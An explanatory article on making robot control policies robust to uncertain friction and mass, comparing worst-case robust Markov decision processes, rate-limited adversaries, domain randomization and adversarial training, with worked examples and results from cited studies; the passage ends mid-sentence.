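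The approach can also provide a guarantee for a whole range. If a plan works at the worst friction value between 0.35 and 0.70, it works at every value in that range, however likely each one is. But this guarantee depends on finding the worst value. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that classical methods give strong guarantees but are intractable for all but small systems. Larger systems need a trained adversary, which may miss the worst case, so its failure to topple a robot is evidence of robustness but not proof. Training can also become unstable if the adversary learns faster than the robot and disturbs it too aggressively.

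Critics reply that this caution makes the robot perform worse every day to protect it from events that will not happen. Nakanishi and colleagues describe a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The wide bridge is the better choice in fog, but a traveller who always assumes fog will take the longer route even on clear days.

The assumed adversary may also be able to make changes that would not happen in reality. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum whose mass and length can change at every time step. Guarding against this means preparing for combinations that "might not occur in practice", since real rods do not change length from one moment to the next. In a stock-control example from *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an adversary that can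 react to each order can make demand low whenever the shop orders a lot and high whenever it orders little, which real customers would not do.

Zouitine and colleagues measured how this caution affects performance on five simulated robots, at 1,000 combinations of physical parameters. They scaled the scores so that training on nominal values scored 0 and a standard form of worst-case training scored 1. Domain randomization, which trains a policy on parameter values drawn at random from chosen ranges, scored 0.52 at the worst combination and 1.68 on average. Worst-case training therefore did clearly worse on average. It did better at the worst combination, but those scores varied so much between training runs that this advantage is uncertain.

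A repeat of the worst-case training limited the adversary to slight parameter changes at each step. The new policies scored 1.02 at the worst combination of parameters and 2.91 on average. In this experiment, most of the performance loss came from letting the adversary change the physics too fast, and little from training for the worst case.

Engineers can use worst-case planning to protect a robot across a range of values without knowing how likely each value is, as its advocates argue. Its critics rightly add that the adversary's freedom to change the value within that range matters as much as the range itself. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) formally distinguishes adversaries that vary their choice over time from stationary ones, which keep the same choice. The right limit on this freedom depends on the parameter. Slow drift is a suitable assumption for joint wear, but not for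 payload or floor friction, which can change within a single step.

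## What does the difference look like in mathematics?

Let J(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π when the physical parameters have the value θ. An engineer who does not know θ has to reduce this function to one score per policy. The score depends on whether θ varies independently of the policy or takes whatever value harms that policy most. It also depends on whether θ can change during the task, if the task has many steps.

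### Three goals

If the engineer has a probability distribution *p* over parameter values, such as a record of a floor's friction, the obvious goal is the highest mean return:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\theta)\big].$$

Domain randomization pursues this goal. A more cautious engineer may care only about the bad days and maximize the mean of the worst few per cent of cases. The name for this quantity is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For the worst fraction α of cases it is

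$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q_u(\pi)\,du,$$

where $q_u(\pi)$ is the return that the policy falls short of in a fraction *u* of cases. With α = 1 this is the ordinary mean. The most cautious goal uses no probabilities at all. It takes the minimum over an uncertainty set Θ, the set of parameter values against which the engineer wants protection:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\theta\in\Theta} J(\pi,\theta).$$

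In the first formula, *p* is the same for every policy. In the last, the minimum comes after the choice of π, so each policy is evaluated at the value of θ that is worst for it. This models an attacker who knows the policy. CVaR lies in between because the distribution is fixed but each policy has its own worst cases.

Suppose a wheeled robot moves boxes across a floor that is usually dry, sometimes damp and occasionally oily. One policy takes a run-up and shoves the box, and the other pushes it steadily. On oil the pushing robot's wheels spin, while the shoving robot still has some momentum. With invented returns, the three goals give these scores:

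| | Shove | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor (90% of days) | 100 | 80 |
| Damp floor (9%) | 40 | 70 |
| Oily floor (1%) | 20 | 10 |
| Mean | 93.8 | 78.4 |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 38 | 64 |
| Minimum | 20 | 10 |

Shoving wins on the mean and the minimum, but pushing wins on the worst tenth. Under CVaR, pushing wins for any α between about 1.3% and 23%, so the engineer's choice of α can also decide the result. The minimum is just as sensitive to the choice of Θ. If the engineer leaves out oil, which occurs on one day in a hundred, pushing wins by 70 to 40.

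### The robust Bellman update

The standard model for the many decisions a robot makes in a run is the Markov decision process. It consists of states *s*, actions *a*, a reward *r*, and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. A robust Markov decision process replaces each distribution with a set of possible ones, $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. If friction may be anywhere between 0.35 and 0.70, the set for taking a bend at a certain speed contains one distribution for each friction value.

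A procedure called robust value iteration finds the highest return *v*(*s*) that the robot can guarantee from each state. It starts from any guess, such as zero everywhere, and repeats the robust Bellman update:

$$v_{n+1}(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v_n(s')\big].$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. For each possible next state *s′*, add the reward for getting there to the discounted value of being there.
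2. Average these sums over the next states, using one distribution *p* from the set.
3. Find the distribution that makes the average lowest.
4. Do this for every action, and keep the action whose lowest average is highest.

Without the third step, this is the ordinary Bellman update for known dynamics. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that each round reduces the largest error in *v* to at most γ times its previous size, so the values converge from any first guess.

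Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a fast lap of a warehouse and 6 for a slow one. The robot gets stuck at the end of a fast lap with probability between 0.02 and 0.20, and at the end of a slow lap with probability between 0 and 0.02. Once stuck, it earns nothing more. Let γ be 0.9. Starting from zero, the first update gives a value of 10, for a fast lap. In the second, a fast lap is worth 10 + 0.9 × 0.80 × 10 = 17.2 and a slow one 6 + 0.9 × 0.98 × 10 = 14.8. Fast laps stay ahead until the fifth update, when future laps are worth enough that the lower risk of getting stuck outweighs the 4 extra points. The values then climb to 50.8, which the robot can guarantee by always driving slowly. Always driving fast guarantees only 35.7. Under a twin with nominal probabilities of 0.05 for fast laps and 0.01 for slow ones, driving fast would have looked better, with a predicted return of 69.0 against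 55.0.

### Fixed or changing dynamics

The update takes a new minimum at every step, as if the floor could change between one lap and the next. The engineer may have meant a floor whose friction is unknown but constant. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) trace the distinction between static and dynamic models to Garud Iyengar's 2005 work. One set of dynamics holds for the whole run in the static model, while an imagined adversary may choose new dynamics at every step in the dynamic model. Zouitine et al. point out that many applications call for the static model, but most algorithms, including robust value iteration, solve the dynamic one.

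An adversary who can change the dynamics is also free to leave them alone, so a policy's guaranteed return in the dynamic model is never higher than in the static one. Iyengar proved that the two are equal under two conditions. The policy must be stationary, meaning that its choice of action depends only on the current state and not on the time or on anything that happened earlier. The uncertainty set must also be rectangular, meaning that the worst dynamics can be picked separately for each state, or for each state and action. For such a policy and such a set $\mathcal{P}$,

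$$\min_{P_0,P_1,P_2,\ldots\in\mathcal{P}} J\big(\pi;P_0,P_1,P_2,\ldots\big)\;=\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J(\pi;P),$$

where $P_t$ is the dynamics at step *t*.

This is because a stationary policy presents the adversary with an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the adversary's actions are the possible dynamics. Such a process always has a best action for each state, regardless of history. The adversary can therefore do maximum harm by choosing the same dynamics at every visit to a state, and a fixed world could have those same dynamics.

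Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson use this result to build a method that deals only with fixed dynamics. It finds the best policy for one set of dynamics, searches for the fixed dynamics that harm that policy most, and adds them to a list. It then finds the next policy by rating each action at its lowest value across the listed dynamics. The method stops when the search finds no dynamics worse than those on the list. Each round needs only ordinary training, but the search for the worst case limits how good the result can be.

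The equality does not hold for a policy that learns during the run. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example that can be adapted to a robot choosing repeatedly between two corridors. One corridor is always open and earns the robot a point each time it passes through. The other is always blocked, and the robot does not know which is which. Each trip takes two steps. The best stationary policy is to toss a coin every time, because any fixed preference could be for the wrong corridor. With γ = 0.99, this guarantees a return of 24.9. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, then stay with that corridor if it is open and switch if it is blocked. This guarantees 49.3, just short of the 49.7 for a robot that knew the right corridor from the start.

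Memory helps here only because the world stays the same. If an adversary can swap the corridors before each trip, the robot learns nothing about the next trip from the last one, and it can guarantee no more than the coin's 24.9. If the adversary can swap them after seeing which one the robot has picked, every trip fails and the guarantee is zero. The robot is equally uncertain about the corridors in all of these cases, and only the timing of the adversary's choice differs.

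The robust Bellman update above would return zero for this problem because it takes the minimum after the robot chooses an action. To get 24.9, the update has to let the robot choose at random and make the adversary commit to a layout before the action is drawn. Robust policies may therefore need randomness, which is never necessary when the dynamics are known.

In some static problems, memory also cannot raise the guarantee. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves this for sets that are rectangular by state and action, and for sets that are rectangular by state and convex, which means that any mixture of two permitted dynamics is also permitted. The proof does not apply to the corridor problem because its set has only two members. If the engineer adds all the mixtures, the set includes a building in which each corridor works on a random half of the trips. Memory does not help there, and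 the guarantee drops to 24.9.

That is a poor reason to build a robot without a memory. A policy that follows whichever corridor has worked more often does as well as a coin flip in the half-and-half building and better in every other one. The guarantee covers only the worst building, so it doesn't reflect the improvement in the others.

### Rectangularity

Physical parameters rarely produce rectangular sets. Zouitine and colleagues describe a pendulum in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*. Suppose a motor swings it, and the mass of its weight is unknown but lies between 0.8 and 1.2 kilograms. Whatever the mass is, it is the same at every angle. A set that is rectangular by state ignores this and includes a pendulum whose weight has a mass of 1.2 kilograms at one angle and 0.8 at the next. If the set is rectangular by state and action, the mass can even depend on what the motor does, so that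 the weight is heavier when the motor pushes harder.

Letting the mass change over time is closely related to letting it differ between states. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, if the adversary can choose again after seeing each state, any uncertainty set has the same effect as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. An engineer who enters a range for one fixed mass and runs robust value iteration may therefore get a policy that guards against a mass that varies with the angle.

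Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, give a minimal example of the information a rectangular set loses. Two states share one unknown distribution *w*, so the possible dynamics are the pairs (*w*, *w*). The smallest rectangular set around them contains every pair (*w*₁, *w*₂), so it no longer requires the two distributions to be equal. With such a set, a robot's experience on the first bend in a warehouse would have no bearing on the second, even if the flooring were the same throughout.

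Researchers accept rectangular sets mainly because the alternatives are hard to compute with. For general sets, even finding the worst case for one given policy is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every such problem in a reasonable time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves this using a robot that earns a reward only in its home state. An adversary tries to keep the robot away from home for as long as possible, under constraints that tie the states together. The adversary's best possible result is a tour that visits every other state once before returning, and deciding whether a network contains such a tour is known to be NP-hard.

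Goyal and Grand-Clement found a compromise in which a small number of underlying factors determine the dynamics in all states, and the adversary may vary each factor independently. Each factor then has consistent effects everywhere, as a floor's friction would. They prove that an efficient algorithm can find the best robust policy for the set of dynamics this allows. In their numerical examples, this policy did better at the nominal values than one computed for a set that was rectangular by state, and it also improved the worst case.

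### A spring that shakes itself apart

A weight on a spring shows how much can depend on whether a parameter stays fixed. Its motion follows

$$x'' + 0.04\,x' + k(t)\,x = 0,$$

where *x* is the distance from the resting position. The middle term is damping, which slows the weight down, and *k* is the stiffness of the spring relative to the weight's mass. The equation could describe a robot arm with a slightly flexible joint that has just been knocked. The engineer knows only that *k* lies between 0.9 and 1.1.

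If the stiffness *k* is constant, the arm settles down whatever the value of *k*, because its swing shrinks in proportion to $e^{-0.02t}$. Half a cycle lasts about $\pi/\sqrt{k}$, or 3.0 to 3.3 units of time, so the swing loses 5.8% to 6.4% of its width every half cycle.

Now suppose an adversary sets *k* to 1.1 whenever the weight is moving in towards the centre and to 0.9 whenever it is moving out. Leave the damping aside for a moment. A weight released at distance *A* reaches the centre with speed $A\sqrt{1.1}$. The softer spring then takes longer to stop it, and it comes to rest at

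$$A\sqrt{1.1/0.9}\approx 1.106\,A.$$

Damping removes about 6% of that amplitude, leaving 1.038 *A*. The swing therefore grows by about 4% every half cycle and doubles in about 19 half cycles. With constant stiffness, it would shrink to about 30% of its original width in the same number of half cycles. The adversary supplies the extra energy by stiffening the spring when it is fully stretched, which takes work. Softening the spring at the centre, where it is slack, returns none of that work.

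An engineer could test every constant stiffness from 0.9 to 1.1 and never see the swing grow. The static and dynamic models give different worst cases here even though the robot does nothing, which is a stationary policy. Rectangularity fails because a single value of *k* applies at every position of the weight. The adversary's rule depends only on whether the weight is moving in or out, so it belongs to the smallest rectangular set containing the possible springs. Robust value iteration would therefore return the growing swing as the worst case. That is correct if somebody can alter the joint's stiffness at will, but far too pessimistic if the stiffness is fixed and only its value is unknown.

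A model meant to be static can easily include the adversary's switching by accident. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) writes the dynamics as a nominal part plus a correction that depends on time, state and action, and takes the worst case over the correction's parameters, which are chosen once. If the only parameter is a constant stiffness, the model is static in the ordinary sense. If the parameters are the weights of a neural network that computes the correction, a single choice of weights can produce a smooth version of the switching.

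Natural changes in stiffness, such as those from warming or wear, are usually much slower than the swing. If *k* drifted from 1.1 to 0.9 over many cycles, an undamped swing would widen by about 5% in total, while damping removes 6% every half cycle. To a first approximation, the swing can grow only if *k* can change by more than about 0.13 per unit of time, which is fast enough for *k* to cross its whole range in a quarter of a cycle. Ruling out such fast changes therefore rules out the growing swing, even if *k* can still take any value in its range.

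### Limiting the rate of change

Zouitine and colleagues turned this idea into a general model, the time-constrained robust Markov decision process. The adversary may choose any parameters in the uncertainty set but can move them only a limited distance at each step:

$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rVert\le L.$$

With *L* = 0 the parameters never change, and if *L* is as large as the whole range, the adversary can pick any value at any time. The right *L* depends on how long a step lasts. For the spring, the borderline would be about 0.0013 in a simulation with 100 steps per unit of time.

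The limit makes the adversary's options depend on where the parameters are now, so the model treats θ as part of the state. The adversary then chooses a change *b* and no longer a value:

$$v_{n+1}(s,\theta)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lVert b\rVert\le L}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v_n(s',\theta+b)\big].$$

This update converges as the earlier one does, and it does not need a rectangular set. However, it produces a policy that has to know θ at every moment, and real robots rarely do. Zouitine and colleagues therefore tried three algorithms that differ in what the policy can observe:

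- Oracle-TC gives the policy the current state and the true parameters.
- Stacked-TC replaces the parameters with the previous state and action, which contain clues to them. A leg that moved less than expected may be heavier than expected.
- Vanilla TC gives the policy only the current state.

The proof of convergence covers only Oracle-TC. For the other two, the paper proves a limit on how much the guaranteed return can change from one step to the next, but the limit is loose. If the next-state probabilities can shift by 0.001 in total per step and the rewards stay the same, then with γ = 0.99 the limit allows the guaranteed return to change by up to 9.9 per step, when the highest possible return is 100. After about ten steps, the total change allowed is about as large as the highest possible return, so the theorem no longer gives a useful limit.

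The evidence for these algorithms is therefore mostly experimental. Zouitine and colleagues used five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters. For the two-legged Walker, these were the friction of the ground and the masses of the torso and a thigh. The ranges were very wide; friction, for example, could be anything from 0.1 to 4.0, with a nominal value of 0.7. The researchers rescaled every range to run from 0 to 1 and set *L* to 0.001, so a parameter needed at least 1,000 steps, a full episode, to cross its range.

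They combined each algorithm with two existing forms of adversarial training, in which a second program learns to choose parameters that harm the policy. They trained for five million steps and repeated the training with ten random seeds. They then froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it for another five million steps, under the same limit on the rate of change. The table shows these results beside the scores at the worst fixed combination of parameters, on the same scale as before. For the three new algorithms, it shows the versions built on that same standard method.

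| Training | Slow adversary | Worst fixed combination |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal values | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 |
| Worst case, no rate limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vanilla TC | 2.90 | 1.02 |
| Stacked-TC | 2.10 | 0.58 |
| Oracle-TC | 3.07 | 0.39 |

Against a slow adversary, all three rate-limited algorithms clearly beat standard worst-case training. A policy trained without the rate limit scored only 1.39, even when Zouitine and colleagues gave it the true parameters. The training method also mattered. With the other form of adversarial training, vanilla TC scored 1.46, no better than domain randomization.

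Information from the previous step did not reliably help. Stacked-TC did better than vanilla TC on the Hopper and the Walker but much worse on a humanoid that had to stand up, which lowered its average. With the other form of adversarial training, the stacked version scored higher overall, 1.78 to 1.46. The corridor example proves that memory can be valuable, but one remembered step may be too little to identify three parameters, or the policy may not have learned to use it.

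The last column of the table is harder to explain, because the raw returns are lower at the worst fixed combination of parameters than against a slow adversary. A slow adversary can always leave the parameters where they are, so if it could also choose where they start, the best such adversary would be at least as damaging to a policy as any fixed combination. On the four-legged Ant, vanilla TC earned 7,181 against the slow adversary and −271 at the worst fixed combination. Standard worst-case training earned less than vanilla TC against the slow adversary (5,622) but more at the worst fixed combination (2,323). The likely explanation is that the adversary could not choose the starting point and had too little time to reach the worst corner of the range.

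A rate limit therefore protects a robot from slow changes only if the starting values are reasonable. They might be reasonable after a morning calibration, but not when the robot enters an unfamiliar building.

Zouitine and colleagues also tested the policies on parameters that changed at random by up to 0.1 per step, a hundred times the limit used to train the rate-limited policies. On the Walker, vanilla TC still scored 4,931, compared with 4,371 for domain randomization and 4,176 for standard worst-case training. On the Ant, domain randomization scored slightly higher than vanilla TC, 7,572 to 7,156. Fast changes did little damage when they were random, much as a spring whose stiffness varied at random would seldom stiffen and soften at the right moments to make the swing grow.

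## Does training across many simulated values of friction and mass make a robot robust?

Domain randomization, which trains a policy in simulations with randomly drawn parameters, often makes a robot robust to values of friction and mass inside the training ranges, but usually makes it somewhat less precise. It does not guarantee robustness outside those ranges, and it cannot expose the policy to physical effects that the simulator doesn't model. It also gives little protection against an attacker who can search for the policy's weaknesses.

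### The training procedure

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used the method to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. The procedure has four steps:

1. The engineers choose which parameters to vary and a range for each. Peng and colleagues varied 95, including the mass of every link in the arm, the damping of every joint, and the mass and friction of the puck.
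2. At the start of each attempt, the program draws a value for every parameter. It holds quantities such as mass and friction constant until the attempt ends.
3. The policy tries to push the puck to the target in this simulated world, which takes about four seconds of simulated time.
4. The program adjusts the policy to raise its average reward over many such attempts, then returns to step 2.

The puck's friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 5, and each link's mass ranged from a quarter of its default to four times its default. The program drew friction values on a logarithmic scale, so about 59% were below 1. Drawing them evenly would have put more than 80% above 1, which is higher than for most real surfaces. Training took around 100 million simulated steps, or eight hours on a 100-core cluster.

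Peng and colleagues did little to calibrate the simulator, and the real arm moved quite differently from the simulated one when given the same commands. A policy trained without randomization failed in all 10 attempts on the real arm, while a policy of the same type trained with randomization succeeded in 8 of 12.

### Why memory helps

A policy that responds only to the current state has to compromise between the parameter values it might encounter. Suppose a robot strikes each box once to send it to a mark 20 centimetres away, and the table's friction coefficient is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6. The right speed is 1.08 metres per second if the coefficient is 0.3 and 1.53 if it is 0.6. If the penalty is the square of the distance from the mark, the best single speed is 1.19 metres per second. At that speed, the boxes stop 4 centimetres past the mark with the lower friction and 8 centimetres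 short of it with the higher.

A policy with memory can use its first strike as a measurement. If the box slid 24 centimetres, the table is the slippery one, and the next strike can be exactly right. The policy only has to learn that a long slide calls for a softer strike next time, whereas explicit estimation methods calculate a friction coefficient. As with the two corridors, memory helps only because the conditions stay the same from one try to the next.

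Peng and colleagues gave one policy a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier states and actions from step to step. It succeeded in 89% of 28 attempts on the real arm. A policy that saw only the last eight states and actions succeeded in 70% of 20, little better than the 67% of the policy with no memory. With so few attempts, part of the recurrent policy's lead could be chance, but that policy also learned faster and did best in simulation. The researchers then attached a bag of crisps to the underside of the puck, which reduced its friction and changed how it touched the table. The recurrent policy still succeeded in 91% of attempts.

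They also trained recurrent policies with one quantity at a time held fixed. Success on the real arm fell to 48% when the puck's friction was fixed and to 64% when the masses of the arm's links were fixed. It fell even lower, to 29%, when the time between actions was fixed, and to 25% without noise in the simulated sensor readings. Randomizing only friction and mass may therefore miss the differences between the simulation and the real robot that most affect success.

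### How engineers choose the ranges

The idea of randomizing a simulator dates back to at least 1997, when, according to *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), Nick Jakobi proposed slightly varying everything in a simulator that has a basis in reality and completely randomizing everything else. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues applied the idea to images. They trained a neural network only on simulated pictures with unrealistic random textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. They hoped that, with enough variety in the simulator, reality would look like just another variation. Peng and colleagues extended this approach from appearance to physics.

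The ranges are hard to choose by hand because narrow ones may leave out the real robot and wide ones may prevent the policy from ever learning the task. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), researchers at OpenAI used a program that widens the ranges during training. Each range begins as a single calibrated value. The program repeatedly picks a parameter, sets it to one end of its current range, draws the others at random from their own ranges, and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program moves that end outwards by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the program moves the end back in. The task therefore gets harder only as the policy improves. When the researchers trained new policies on fixed ranges instead, wider ranges made learning slower.

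The methods were compared on a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to a series of requested orientations, up to 50 in a row. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand. The policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 successful turns before it dropped the block or ran out of time. With automatic ranges and the same training time, the average was 13.3, and a much longer run at a larger scale raised it to 32.0. In simulation, the policy with hand-chosen ranges had scored 42.5 and its automatic counterpart 40.5, so the simulated scores did not predict the difference. The simulated test drew its parameters from the hand-chosen ranges, which evidently did not represent the real hand well.

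The same experiments show that a randomized policy can fail when hardware changes. A policy from an earlier OpenAI project had averaged 18.8 turns on the real hand, but it averaged only 4.0 when the researchers ran it again after changes to the physical set-up.

The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes several later methods that use real data or language models to set the ranges of simulated values. SimOpt (2019) adjusts the ranges until simulated motions match recordings of the real robot. BayRn (2021) tries a set of ranges, measures how well the resulting policy performs on the real robot, and uses the result to choose the next set. DrEureka (2024) has a language model write the ranges and the reward. It matched human-designed pipelines and trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball.

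These methods have not replaced hand-chosen ranges. He and Xu conclude that ranges "stay largely empirical", and simple ones remain in use. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, multiplies a robot's default joint stiffness and damping by random factors between 0.3 and 3.0. Other work changes how often each value comes up. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, more often draw the dynamics on which the current policy performs worst.

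### A test with lighter and heavier robots

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of randomizing a single parameter, mass. Their policies had to keep simulated machines balanced while updating the controls as rarely as possible, to reduce communication. At each update, the policy chose an action and how long to hold it. If a safety layer, called run-time assurance, predicted that the machine would tilt too far, it substituted an action from a conventional backup controller and scheduled the next update as soon as possible.

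The researchers trained one set of policies at the nominal mass and another with masses drawn evenly from 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal. They tested both sets for 100 episodes at each of several masses. The table shows the percentage of updates in which the safety layer stepped in.

| Machine and true mass | Trained at nominal mass | Trained with random masses |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 0.7 × nominal | 30.5% | 0% |
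| Pendulum, 1.3 × nominal | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| Cart-pole, 0.7 × nominal | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| Cart-pole, 1.3 × nominal | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor, 0.7 × nominal | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Quadrotor, 1.3 × nominal | 0.1% | 0.9% |

A lighter pendulum or cart-pole responds faster to the same push, so a policy trained for the nominal mass holds its actions for too long. Training on random masses almost eliminated this problem. It did not help the heavier pendulum, even though its mass, 1.3 times nominal, was well inside the training range. The quadrotor, a four-rotor drone restricted here to a vertical plane, had a larger safety margin and needed almost no help with either policy.

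Randomization made the policies less dependent on the safety layer, but it did not prevent any crashes, because the safety layer kept the machines stable even with the policies trained at the nominal mass. The randomized policies performed slightly worse at the nominal mass on these three machines. On the pendulum, for example, the average time between updates fell from 0.396 to 0.389 seconds. On a more realistic quadrotor that could move in three dimensions, it fell from 0.302 to 0.276 seconds, and randomization brought no benefit because the safety layer never had to intervene with either policy. Each policy was trained only once, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

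### Wider ranges or better measurements?

Haroon and colleagues centred their range on the correct mass. An engineer who does not know the correct value can either widen the range or spend time measuring the robot. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared these options using a simulated pendulum in place of a real robot. Its true mass was 2.0 and its length 1.5, while the engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. Before training, a program could apply random torques to the "real" pendulum for 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 short runs and estimate the two values from its noisy motion. The policy then trained either at the estimate alone or across a range extending up to 50% above and below it.

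Scores were negative, and values closer to zero were better. With no measurements, every policy scored between −717 and −771. Five measurement runs improved the score to about −420, and ten improved it to −344. Further runs made little difference, and the best score was −337. When any measurements were available, the policies trained only at the estimate did best, and training across the widest band lowered the score by 165 to 198 points.

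These results might only mean that a range around a bad guess misses the true values. Rizvi and Tomar therefore tried a range from 0.3 to 3.0 for both parameters, which contained the true values. The resulting policy scored −749, no better than training on the wrong guess. They explain that a policy trained to handle every pendulum in such a wide range is mediocre on any one of them. They do not describe giving the policy a memory, which might have helped it identify the pendulum it was controlling. They trained each policy for 75,000 steps and acknowledge that this may have been too few for the widest ranges.

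The advantage of measuring also depended on how easy measurement was. With twice as much sensor noise, the program needed about 50 runs to get the full benefit. When the initial guess was even less accurate and there were no measurements, a wide band did help. The pendulum was well suited to measurement because it had only two unknowns and the simulator had the right equations. Rizvi and Tomar expect wide ranges to be more valuable when the equations are wrong, since measurement cannot then make the simulator match the robot.

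One recommendation is to measure what can be measured and randomize the rest. *PIN-WM* (2025), a method for pushing and flipping objects, does this by fitting a physical model to data and then varying it slightly. *PIN-WM* argues that sampling parameters uniformly and without constraints covers far more conditions than occur in the real world and often produces overcautious policies.

### What randomization does not cover

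If engineers randomize friction between 0.3 and 0.7, the policy is never trained on surfaces as slippery as ice. Lee (2026) says in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that randomization can help when the real system lies within or near the variations in training, but does not guarantee robustness to arbitrary conditions. A policy may work slightly outside the training range, but the training does not show how far outside.

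Even within the training ranges, rare combinations of values have little effect on training. Suppose a policy fails only when friction, payload and motor strength are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. If each value is drawn independently and uniformly, this happens in about one episode in 1,000. Even if all of those episodes had zero reward, the average reward would fall by only about 0.1%, so training would provide only a weak signal to correct the failure.

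Drawing each parameter independently can also produce objects that cannot exist. An object's moment of inertia measures how hard it is to set spinning. If the object weighs 1 kilogram and no part of it is more than 10 centimetres from the axis it turns around, its moment of inertia cannot exceed 0.01 kilogram metres squared. A program that draws mass and moment of inertia separately may give this object a value four times that limit. Lee warns that such combinations can teach a policy the wrong lessons, and recommends ranges that account for how the parameters depend on one another.

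Loss of precision is a more common complaint. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes policies trained on wide ranges as "robust but inefficient" and proposes letting them keep adapting after deployment. *Body Randomization Reduces the Sim-to-Real Gap for Compliant Quadruped Locomotion* cites a 2018 experiment by Jie Tan and colleagues in which randomized physics made a four-legged robot more stable but lowered its performance. That trade-off may suit a robot that carries parcels over rough ground, but not one that has to insert a peg into a tight hole.

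Finally, varying a simulator's parameters does not correct its equations, as with the six-legged robot trained without static friction. According to He and Xu, Tan's team also found that randomization was not enough until they improved their model of the motors. Cloth is harder still, because simulators represent its behaviour poorly. In a 2018 experiment that the survey describes, a policy trained with random images and physics succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest cloth task, but only about 40% at folding a cloth diagonally and 47% at hanging one up.

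Engineers can partly compensate for physics missing from a simulation by adding random disturbances to it. The OpenAI team disturbed the simulated hand using neural networks with random, untrained weights, hoping to cover effects their simulator did not model. Training with such disturbances can make a policy more tolerant of unexpected conditions, but the policy does not learn from them how static friction or cloth behaves.

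### A softer gripper

A change to the robot's body can compensate for some of the remaining error. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation* (Hughes, 2026) reports an experiment with a robot that picks up objects. The robot's policy was trained with domain randomization in a simulator that treated the gripper as rigid. On the real robot, the researchers could replace the rigid gripper with a compliant one, which gives way when it presses against something, without retraining the policy.

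The researchers then raised the table by 6 millimetres. The robot lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts with the rigid gripper and 63.3% with the compliant one. Safety stops interrupted 53.3% of attempts with the rigid gripper and 16.7% with the compliant one.

Compliance reduces the contact force caused by a position error, even if the robot does not detect the error. Suppose the table has been raised by 6 millimetres and the policy still sends the gripper to the old height. If the gripper and arm have a combined stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, the contact force is 60 newtons, which could well trigger a safety stop. At 1 newton per millimetre, the force is 6 newtons.

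Hughes also reports results for unfamiliar objects. Compliance improved results in most of the reported conditions, but more than a third of attempts on the raised table still failed. The raised table was also an error in position. A soft gripper would not correct a wrong estimate of mass, and it would sag more than a rigid gripper under a heavy object.

### Does it also resist attack?

To test this, Zhang and colleagues disturbed their simulated humanoid either at random or with a trained adversary, with the same limits on both. Under random disturbance, a policy trained without disturbances succeeded in 77.3% of attempts, and one trained with randomization succeeded in 94.4%. Both policies failed every time against the adversary.

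Random training seldom includes the sequences an attacker would choose. For example, if each push is equally likely to come from the left or the right, ten pushes in a row will all come from the right about once in 1,000 sets of ten.

The adversary in this experiment altered the robot's sensor readings, commands, controller settings and joint torques, but not its friction or mass. An attacker who can change only physical parameters, and only slowly, has fewer options. In experiments by Zouitine and colleagues, randomization helped against this kind of attacker, but helped much less at the worst fixed combination of parameters. An attacker who can set the conditions before the robot starts, for example by loading it badly and greasing the floor, could aim for that combination.

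## Does training against a simulated opponent protect a robot from changes in friction and mass?

Adversarial training, in which a policy learns while a second program tries to make it fail, can prepare a robot for friction and mass values not seen in training, but not reliably. With a single adversary, it did worse than domain randomization in most of the direct comparisons below, although some recent variants did better. It protects more reliably against the kinds of disturbances the adversary applies.

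### How the training works

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, gave the method its usual form. They call the robot's policy the protagonist. The adversary, a second policy, observes the same state and pushes on chosen parts of the robot's body, such as the feet of a simulated two-legged walker. At each step, the adversary's reward is the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. Training alternates between the two:

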